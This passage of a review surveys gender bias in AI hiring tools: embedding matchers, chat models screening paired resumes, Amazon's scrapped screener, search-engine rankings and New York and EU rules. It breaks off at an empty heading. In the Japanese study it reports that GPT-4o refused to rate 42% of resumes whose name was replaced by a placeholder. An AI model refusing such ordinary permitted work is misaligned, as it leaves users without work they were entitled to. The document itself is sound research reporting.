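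Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 artificial job applicants. Each applicant has a short biography and figures for education, experience and other qualifications. Each also has several suitability scores, including a fair one and one with a gender bias built in. For each embedding model, they trained a neural network to predict the gender-biased score, as an employer with biased records would. They then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores were also in the network's top 100. The published percentages imply that 49 of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores were men and 51 were women.

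The recall gap below is the difference between the share of these men that the network found and the share of these women that it found. The scrubbed biographies have no names, pronouns or titles.

| Embedding model | Gender predicted, original | Recall gap, original | Gender predicted, scrubbed | Recall gap, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 0.568 | 74.5% | 0.190 |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 0.627 | 75.7% | 0.208 |
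| BERT | 99.0% | 0.526 | 77.4% | 0.150 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 0.545 | 76.8% | 0.129 |
| MPNet | 99.3% | 0.545 | 77.0% | 0.150 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 0.486 | 75.4% | 0.129 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4% | 0.526 | 74.9% | 0.209 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 0.488 | 80.2% | 0.151 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 0.527 | 76.6% | 0.089 |

Models that encode more gender information do not have consistently larger gaps. The accuracy of gender prediction has a correlation with the recall gap of −0.35 for the original biographies and −0.38 for the scrubbed ones, so the models that revealed more gender information had slightly smaller gaps. However, those models tended to have larger overall differences between women's and men's predicted scores, with correlations of about 0.4. The balance of women and men in the top 100 had no link to gender prediction accuracy for the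 original biographies, while for the scrubbed ones the models that revealed more gender information were somewhat fairer (0.49). None of these correlations is statistically significant, which with nine models would require a correlation stronger than about 0.67 in either direction.

A moderate link between encoded gender and unfairness could easily go unnoticed in these results. All nine models revealed nearly everyone's gender in the original biographies, which leaves little variation to correlate with unfairness. One extra woman in the top 100 changes the recall gap by about 0.02, so a few applicants could change the models' ranking. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tuned each network separately for accuracy and fairness, so some of the differences between models reflect the tuning.

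Scrubbing had a much clearer effect. It lowered the average accuracy of gender prediction from 98% to about 77% and the average recall gap from 0.54 to 0.16. The networks' top 100 contained 19 to 25 women with the original biographies and 40 to 48 with the scrubbed ones. Across all 18 results, encoded gender correlates strongly with unfairness, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the scrubbing. Removing gender information from one system can therefore make it much fairer, even though the amount of gender information doesn't help in choosing between systems.

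Adversarial training also helped on the original biographies, lowering the recall gap for every model and bringing the average down to 0.31. That is still about twice the average gap with scrubbing alone. Combining the two methods gave an average of 0.19, slightly worse than scrubbing alone. Rus and colleagues instead found no benefit from replacing gendered words and a large benefit from adversarial training. The texts may explain the difference, since biographies are full of "he" and "she", while the Dutch resumes were already anonymised and seldom contained such words.

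Gender prediction is only one way to measure bias in text embeddings. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) computed the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies in the same occupation, taking a lower similarity to mean more bias. One model scored 0.776, and a version fine-tuned to reproduce a teacher model's outputs scored 0.599. Yadav rejected WEAT for recruitment models because its short word lists bear little resemblance to resumes.

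The fine-tuning technique, knowledge distillation, seemed to make the model much more biased. But when Yadav re-centred the embeddings by subtracting their average, or removed the directions along which they varied most, the difference became unstable and in some cases reversed. Re-centring doesn't change the straight-line distance between any two texts, so a matcher that uses this distance, like the one in the Dutch study, would recommend the same jobs either way. A bias score that depends on such processing choices is therefore a poor predictor of what a matcher will recommend.

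### Ranking the same resume under different names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B, without any fine-tuning on hiring data. They used the models to match 554 real resumes with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. To each resume they added a first name typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men, followed by the surname Williams, using 120 first names in all.

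Each model ranked the resumes by cosine similarity to each job description. Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% and tested whether each group made up an equal share. Because the groups' resumes differed only in the names, any difference had to come from the names. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

| Comparison | Men favoured | Women favoured | No significant difference |
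|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White names | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black names | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

The first row, with men favoured in 14 tests and women in three, is the study's main gender result. In the other two rows, however, women were favoured more often than men among both White and Black names. The rows don't strictly contradict each other, because each comparison has its own pool of resumes and so its own cut-off for the top 10%. But they suggest that the advantage for men depends on where the cut-off falls, so an employer who shortlists 2% of applicants might see a different pattern. The percentages count significant tests and don't show how large the differences were.

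Occupational stereotypes didn't predict which gender a model would favour. The three tests that favoured women all used the same model, and were for engineers, marketing and sales managers, and other sales workers. Only 15% of US engineers are women, and "engineer" typically leans male in embeddings. In human resources, where women hold 76.5% of jobs, no model significantly favoured them. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models have general preferences for some groups and haven't simply learned who does which job. They didn't compute WEAT scores, but a score that tracks women's share of occupations would have wrongly predicted a preference for men in that model's engineering test.

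Names should matter more in a shorter text, because they make up more of it. As expected, when Wilson and Caliskan reduced each resume to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women.

In languages that mark job titles for gender, the form of the title can affect a ranking even when no name is attached. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings for masculine and feminine forms of the same titles in four languages and found some gender bias in every multilingual model tested. A word score might work well here because it measures the title, which is the matcher's only input, but it would also have to separate stereotype from grammar.

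The choice of names can reverse a result. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. With these, the models favoured White names in 85.1% of tests. When the White names were about as common as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first set of names is closer to the applicants an employer would see, while the second better separates the effect of race from that of rarity. Wilson and Caliskan report this reversal only for race, but an auditor comparing women's and men's names would need to check for it too.

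## Language models as resume screeners

Instead of using matching software, an employer can give a chat model a vacancy and a resume and ask for a decision, a rating or a salary. The employer doesn't have to train a screener on past hiring decisions, which removes one source of bias. Outsiders can't run WEAT on the internal embeddings of a closed model such as GPT-4, so researchers use stereotype tests that work through prompts. They measure hiring gaps by showing a model the same resume under different names.

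### The paired-resume test

A researcher makes two copies of a resume, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asks the model about each separately. This method resembles experiments in which researchers send fictitious applications to employers.

Suppose a model screens 100 such pairs. It advances both applicants in 40 pairs, neither in 45, only the woman in 10 and only the man in 5. The women's callback rate is 50% and the men's is 45%, a gap of five percentage points. The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different decisions:

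χ² = (|5 − 10| − 1)² / (5 + 10) = 1.07

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the value would be 16.0. Chat models answer quickly and cheaply, so researchers can run enough pairs to detect very small gaps.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models 48,048 pairs each. They used Kline, Rose and Walters's method to build the applicants' education and work histories, and matched the applicants to about 6,000 entry-level US job postings. They prompted each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

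| Model | Release | Callback rate | Pairs with different decisions | Men's rate minus women's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 5.4% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 10.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | 4.3% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 35% | 13.7% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | 3.8% | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 51% | 4.0% | −0.53 |
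| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | 7.8% | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45% | 7.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 10.4% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | 7.1% | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 5.7% | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Ten models favoured women, though Gemma's gap is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the gaps are small. Claude 3 Haiku's is larger in relative terms because it advanced few applicants of either gender. Its callback rates were about 28% for women and 22% for men, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

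Names can affect a model's answers even when the average gap between men and women is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the man and the woman different answers in 7.1% of pairs, but these differences favoured men about as often as women. That balance doesn't help an applicant whom the model rejects because of her name. The differences may arise because some names help applicants and others hurt them, or because a small change in the prompt tips borderline cases either way.

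The prompts also gave the models little information besides the name. The postings gave only the firm, job title, location and date, and the profiles listed schools, grades and past jobs. In Wilson and Caliskan's matching experiments, shortening the resumes made significant gender differences more common, so full resumes might produce smaller gaps than these prompts did.

### The same test in Japan

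Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. They took 60 real, anonymised US resumes from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models then rated each resume from 1 to 10 under 12 female and 12 male names.

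Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.121 to 0.203. The gap would be this large if the woman scored one point higher in about one pair in six and the scores were equal in the rest. To compare models, Hoffstedde and colleagues divided the average difference by its standard deviation across pairs. The result was 0.383 for GPT-4o, 0.343 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.310 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.153 for DeepSeek-V3. It was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.072, and was not statistically significant for that model.

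The models preferred women for all four jobs. On the same scale, the preference was 0.264 for secretaries, 0.220 for doctors, 0.207 for finance managers and 0.171 for nurses. Occupational stereotypes would predict a preference for men as doctors and finance managers, so they would give the right direction for only two of the four jobs.

Telling the models to disregard names and gender only reduced the average gap from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a drop that could be chance, and Llama's preference for women grew enough to become statistically significant. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but this was bound to happen because the two copies of each resume were then identical. The result therefore doesn't show how well removing names would work on real resumes, which differ in other ways. GPT-4o also refused to rate 42% of the resumes when a placeholder replaced the name.

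### More job offers but lower pay

A preference for women in hiring doesn't carry over to every other decision. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, in separate questions, how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The work comes from a 2024 master's thesis, so its models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old. The researchers used 120 resumes from 24 fields. One experiment varied gendered first names, and another used neutral names such as Jordan followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

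Averaged over all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get a "yes" to the hiring question. If the two groups were the same size, about 57 women would get a "yes" for every 50 men who did. The models also tended to rate women's qualifications higher, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average.

The pay gap was less than three cents per dollar across all fields. The study's most striking figure, 89 cents for women for every dollar for men, comes from one model (Mistral) in one field (consulting), with pronouns and an added statement about diversity. With five resumes per field and more than 1,200 combinations of model, prompt, type of name and field, some large gaps will appear by chance.

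Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a more consistent pay gap in favour of men. They used 2,484 public resumes, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

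The gaps ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year. They usually grew when the prompt asked for an estimate "based on the name only", though the models still received the whole resume. Asking the models to act as a fairness-trained expert didn't reliably reduce the gaps. Adding an instruction to use the entire profile significantly changed only GPT-3.5's gap, which shrank by $321.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the hiring tests, because they measure different outcomes. Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in some of the same models. But Keita and colleagues changed much more than the applicant's name, so we can't tell from their main result whether the models reacted to the applicant's gender or to the description of their work.

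### Separating names from wording

Each version in the Keita study had a name with "Mr", "Mrs" or "Ms", followed by pronouns. It also had an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about how colleagues saw the person. Men's versions used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while women's used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". A clause about affiliations and languages signalled race or ethnicity and was the same for women and men in each group.

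To separate the two kinds of gender cue, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and combined each identity header (the name, title and pronouns) with each kind of wording. Suppose a model gives these salaries:

| | Feminine wording | Masculine wording |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's header | $80,000 | $81,500 |
| Man's header | $81,000 | $82,500 |

Changing only the header adds $1,000, and changing only the wording adds $1,500. A typical woman's version differs from a typical man's in both, so the gap between them is $2,500, and the header accounts for 40% of it. If the header's effect differed between the two columns, the researcher would average the two effects.

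The actual results for four models are below, as percentages of the average salary for the original women's versions.

| Model | Man's header, recruiter | Masculine wording, recruiter | Man's header, senior expert | Masculine wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
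| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Masculine wording raised the salary in all eight cases, while a man's header raised it significantly in four. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter gave men's versions $899 more, but it showed no significant preference for men when the wording was held constant. The same model favoured women in Gao and colleagues' name-only callback test, so a study that mixed names and wording could easily misdescribe how it responds to names.

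The wording effect reflects more than style. "Technical lead" and "people manager" describe different jobs, and the men's phrases also included "senior manager" and "board committee chair". A recruiter might reasonably offer more pay for that experience, whoever the applicant was. Keita and colleagues had a language model generate the phrases and didn't ask people to check that the two sets were equally impressive. When both versions in the main experiment included the phrase "business leader", the total gap stayed positive in all ten combinations but was clearly above zero in only six. A cleaner test would keep the job claims identical and change only words such as "decisive" and "empathetic".

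A per-word bias score might have predicted the direction of the wording effect, since the researchers chose words to fit gender stereotypes. It would have been less useful for choosing between words in the same set. In the main experiment, differences among the adjectives, leadership phrases and sentences within the two sets explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the pay gap. But much of the variation in the pay gap may be noise in the models' answers, and each set had only ten adjectives.

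The results also differ from those for human evaluators. He and Kang found that feminine wording in cover letters raised women's hiring ratings, whereas masculine wording generally raised the models' salary estimates. The models also showed no clear sign of the penalty that Parasurama and colleagues found for women with masculine resumes. The effect of wording differed significantly between women's and men's headers in only one of the eight cases, Mistral as a recruiter. These comparisons are limited because a salary estimate isn't a hiring decision, and nobody in these studies ran the same experiment with callbacks as the outcome.

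Keita and colleagues also had the models write short recommendations, which used more words about warmth for women and more words about assertiveness for men. Most of this difference came from the models repeating words the researchers had put in the resumes. When the resume wording was the same, changing the header had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, and there it made the man's recommendation less assertive. An auditor who scored only the recommendations for gendered words could therefore mistake wording copied from the resumes for a stereotype in the model.

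### Why models might favour women

Gao et al. and Hoffstedde et al. both suggest that post-training causes the preference for women. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and use human ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and less offensive. If the text a model learns from favours men, post-training might overcorrect.

The difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer models fits this explanation, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in Gao and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5-turbo's developers also used human feedback, so post-training in general can't explain the difference, and the newer models' post-training would have to differ in some relevant way.

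The change between generations is less clear in other studies. Gerszberg and colleagues found a strong preference for women in Llama 2 13B, another model from 2023. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues' summary, JobFair, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, found bias against men in at least one industry for seven of ten models. GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in every industry tested. The reversal that Gao and colleagues attribute to model generations may therefore be partly due to their prompt.

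Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black applicants tend to favour women, which a shared cause such as post-training could explain. In their published figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is 0.31 across the 13 models. It falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign of a link among the newer models.

In the Japanese test, the commercial American models favored women most strongly, which Hoffstedde and colleagues note is consistent with post-training playing a role. But the five models came from five developers, so many other differences between them could produce the same pattern. Neither study compared how a model rated the same resumes before and after post-training, which would test the explanation directly.

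It is also uncertain whether there was a preference for men that developers could have overcorrected. Most of the gaps in favour of women in Gao and colleagues' test are smaller than the average 1.2-point advantage that Galos and Coppock found for women among human employers. The similarity to human employers may be a coincidence, since models don't learn from callback records. But a small preference for women isn't in itself evidence that developers overcorrected.

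Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may compensate when a question looks like a test for discrimination. This could explain why women did better on hiring than on pay, if the hiring question is the more obvious test. But they had no evidence for this, and adding a statement about diversity and fairness didn't consistently reduce the gaps.

### Stereotype tests for chat models

Models that favour women in hiring can still associate women with home and men with work. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for these associations that needs no access to embeddings. The paper first shows that GPT-4 passes more obvious tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

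Their Word Association Test gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for 14 school subjects. It assigned five arts or humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects to "boy". The score adds the stereotypical share for each label and subtracts 1:

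bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A perfectly stereotypical answer scores 1, an even split scores 0 and a complete reversal scores −1. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, including four about gender or sexual orientation, and found the expected association for 19 of the stereotypes.

They also tested whether the models made stereotypical choices. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. On this test, a score of 0.5 means no bias and a score of 1 means every choice follows the stereotype.

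The study's preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that in GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical choice by 2.68. If the chance of a stereotypical choice started at 50%, a one-point increase would raise it to 73%, and a more realistic increase of 0.2 would raise it to about 55%.

That relation is weaker evidence than it seems because Bai and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 already had its own word pairings in its context when it made the choice. A model that tends to be consistent with its earlier answers would produce a correlation even if its usual associations had no effect on its decisions. The analysis also compares prompts within one model, not different models. Across the eight models, association scores tended to rise with model size, but bias in the choices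 did not.

The preprint reports that the new score predicted GPT-4's choices better than a score computed from embeddings did. The two scores correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by category. But the embeddings came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, not GPT-4, so a low correlation between the embedding score and GPT-4's choices may be due more to the difference between the two models than to embedding scores in general.

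The choices also have little in common with resume screening. Julia and Ben each get a workshop, so the stereotype affects which one they get, but nobody is turned down. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, as in Gao and colleagues' test. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Bai and colleagues did include a hiring task, with one executive and one secretarial job, but it compared racial and ethnic groups, not women and men.

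### When simple tests pick a different model

A buyer would want a quick test to identify the least biased model. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether simple tests do this for writing tasks. They measured how strongly seven models (three versions of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM) linked 40 occupations with women or men.

The simple tests used WinoBias pronoun sentences and measured the probability of a male or female word after a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. Lum and colleagues counted the pronouns in each text to decide whether it was about a woman or a man.

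Both kinds of test used the same three measures: how closely the genders followed occupational stereotypes, how far they were from an even balance, and whether they leaned towards men overall. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of its family on all three measures in the simple tests, but in only two of nine comparisons across the realistic tasks. Picking one of the three versions at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average.

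Three models are too few to rule out a modest relation, though the pattern for Flan-PaLM was similar. The best model also differed between the realistic tasks, so testing a model on bedtime stories would not replace testing it on user profiles. None of the tasks involved hiring, but resume screening differs from a pronoun sentence at least as much as a bedtime story does.

### Would a stereotype score have predicted the hiring gap?

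None of these studies ran a gender association test and a paired-resume test on the same models. Abdullah X made a similar comparison for social class and found only a weak link. For gender, the closest available comparison is between separate studies that used some of the same models.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' association test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes, three of them about gender. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used a medical version of the test and found an average gender stereotype score of 0.40 across its models. The table shows the overall association scores alongside the hiring results. The DeepSeek versions may differ between studies.

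| Model | Association score | Women's advantage, US callbacks (points) | Women's advantage, Japanese ratings (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.072 (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (medical) | 2.12 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (medical) | not tested | 0.383 |

All four models gave stereotypical answers overall, but every significant hiring result in the table favoured women. The models' bias scores are also nearly the same, while their hiring results vary widely. The scores are averages that include race, religion and health, so a score for gender and careers alone might predict hiring better. But no single score could rank the models correctly for both hiring tests, because Gemini had the smallest preference for women in the US test and a larger one than Llama or DeepSeek in the Japanese test.

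Even for one model, the score can change with the settings. Apsel and Jones compared answers with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it replies. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with reasoning turned on. OpenAI's score fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but this compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini's and Llama's scores hardly changed. Gao and colleagues turned reasoning off for the GPT-5 family, so an association score measured with reasoning on would come from a different setting than the one they tested.

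In several models, women got more job offers but lower salaries, so a score that correctly predicted the direction of one gap would be wrong about the other. Anyone using the score would have to decide in advance which outcome it was meant to predict.

Researchers could test the link directly by giving the 13 models in Gao and colleagues' study an association test that uses the same applicants' names and words from the vacancies. The models would need the same reasoning settings as in the resume screening. With only 13 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

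## Audits of hiring tools in use

The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. Outsiders can seldom test these tools the way they test chat models, by submitting the same resume under two names. The public evidence consists mainly of a news report about Amazon, rankings that researchers copied from job sites, two field experiments, and the audits that New York City requires. None of it compares a tool's word-association score with the tool's results.

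### Amazon's resume screener

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the best-known case. The Reuters report draws on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. They trained the models, which recognised about 50,000 terms, on ten years of resumes, most of them from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

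By 2015, Amazon had realised that its resume-rating tool was not gender-neutral for software developer and other technical jobs. It marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' resumes.

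A word-association score would have helped little here. "Women's" scores as female in any sensible embedding, whether or not the screener built on it is fair. The harm came from the penalty the models attached to the word, which an auditor can find only by examining the models or their ratings. "Executed" might well score as male in an embedding trained on news, but partly because news stories use the word to describe executions.

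Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. That worry was reasonable, since Parasurama and Sedoc later found that a classifier could still guess applicants' gender fairly well after they deleted the 1,000 most revealing words.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin gives no figures for the difference between women's and men's ratings, so the case is evidence that a screener can learn such penalties, but not of their overall size.

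### Rank in resume search engines

Recruiters use resume search engines to find candidates. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen and colleagues (2018) searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. They collected results for about 855,000 candidates and used each candidate's first name to estimate the probability that the candidate was a man.

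The regressions predict the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank, so a coefficient c multiplies the rank by 2^c. On CareerBuilder, the coefficient for being a man was −0.071 among the top 100 candidates. Since 2^−0.071 is about 0.95, a man would appear at about rank 47.6 if a woman with the same visible features appeared at rank 50. The table converts all 12 coefficients this way. The matched columns include only women and men who resembled each other in education, experience, job title and other features.

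| Men's advantage in rank | Top 1,000, all | Top 1,000, matched | Top 100, all | Top 100, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Monster | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| CareerBuilder | 2.7% | 1.4% (n.s.) | 4.8% | 3.7% |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The advantage is consistent but small, and relevance to the search mattered far more. Among Monster's top 100 candidates, having a current job title that matched every search term rather than none multiplied a candidate's rank by 0.41, which would move someone from rank 50 to about rank 20.

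Candidates' features also accounted for most of the raw gap on two of the sites. Among CareerBuilder's top 1,000, women ranked 38 places lower than men on average, but less than one place lower after matching on these features. On Monster, the gap fell from 25 places to five. Part of this drop occurs because average ranks are worse in searches that return more people, and matching compares women and men within the same searches. Matching also discarded about half of CareerBuilder's candidates and nearly two thirds of Monster's.

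On Indeed, women ranked about three places better than men on average, both before and after matching, but the regressions favoured men. This is probably because the regressions used the logarithm of rank, which gives more weight to differences near the top of the list. An auditor could therefore report a small advantage for either gender, depending on the measure.

According to the abstract, which beSpacific reprinted, controlled experiments showed that the three sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature. The remaining advantage must come from something else that differs between women's and men's resumes. That difference could be wording, but the regressions measure only how well a resume's words match the search, not how masculine or feminine the words are.

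A job site can also change its results after an algorithm has scored the candidates. MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that LinkedIn added a separate algorithm to make its recommendations representative by gender, while Monster did not correct for bias in the same way. A WEAT run on the underlying embedding would give the same score with or without this step.

Fair representation is hard to achieve near the top of a ranking. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) found that minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks of many searches, and argues that some of the disparity may be impossible to remove. Part of the difficulty is that a small number of results cannot match most percentages. If women make up 30% of suitable candidates, for example, their share of the first two results can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

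### How applicants and evaluators respond

Besides ranking the people in its database, a hiring tool can affect who applies and how people judge the applicants. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, studied both effects while recruiting a web developer in the United States. They used a commercial tool that reads typed interview answers and gives each applicant a score out of 100.

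Researchers invited 726 people who had expressed interest in a job, about three quarters of them men, to answer interview questions. They told some that AI would evaluate their answers and the rest that a hiring team would.

| Share completing the interview | Told a hiring team would evaluate | Told AI would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 69% |
| Men | 60% | 48% |

Women made up 22% of the applicants who finished when the hiring team was evaluating and 29% when AI was, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of tech workers, women were more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more of them finished under AI.

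Avery and colleagues then paid 507 people in the tech industry, most of them with hiring experience, to rate four applicants each. Evaluators who saw applicants' first names rated women 2.9 points lower than men on a 100-point scale. With names hidden, the difference was 0.2 points. Evaluators who saw both the names and the AI scores rated women 1.1 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

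Avery and colleagues conclude that showing the AI scores closes the gender gap, but the gap in average ratings did not differ significantly with and without the scores (p = 0.22). For the highest ratings, the difference was significant (p = 0.02). When they combined the two experiments in a simulation, AI raised women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%.

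The tool gave women and men nearly equal average scores, 32 and 30, so bias in its scores could not have predicted either the completion rates or the evaluators' ratings. An impact ratio would also miss part of the effect, because it would cover only the 410 people the tool scored and leave out the 316 who never finished.

Avery and colleagues also estimate that using an AI tool would leave fewer women among the top applicants than using no AI only if the tool were substantially biased against women. They assume that evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as the one in the study. Evaluators who noticed that women's scores were always low might discount those scores or take them as confirmation of what they already believed.

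### What the rules ask for

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

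The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the law's scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

The audit must report impact ratios. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women and Asian men.

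New York sets no pass mark, but many auditors compare the ratio with the US four-fifths guideline. Federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). In the example, a rate that low would mean selecting fewer than 40 of the 100 women. The guideline isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

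The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies software as high-risk if it targets job ads, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Developers must manage the software's risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight, and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Employers must tell candidates that they are using the software and assign competent people to oversee it.

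Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to employers depends on the amended text. A separate ban on most software that infers emotions in the workplace has applied since 2 February 2025.

None of these rules requires a word-association score. The New York rule sets minimum calculations, so an auditor may add a WEAT score to the selection rates but can't substitute it for them. If a new tool has no records of real candidates, the auditor must calculate the same rates from test data. The four-fifths guideline compares selection rates and doesn't use word scores. Under the EU Act, a developer could include a word score when examining data for bias, but the Act doesn't specify a bias measure or threshold.

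### What New York's audits contain

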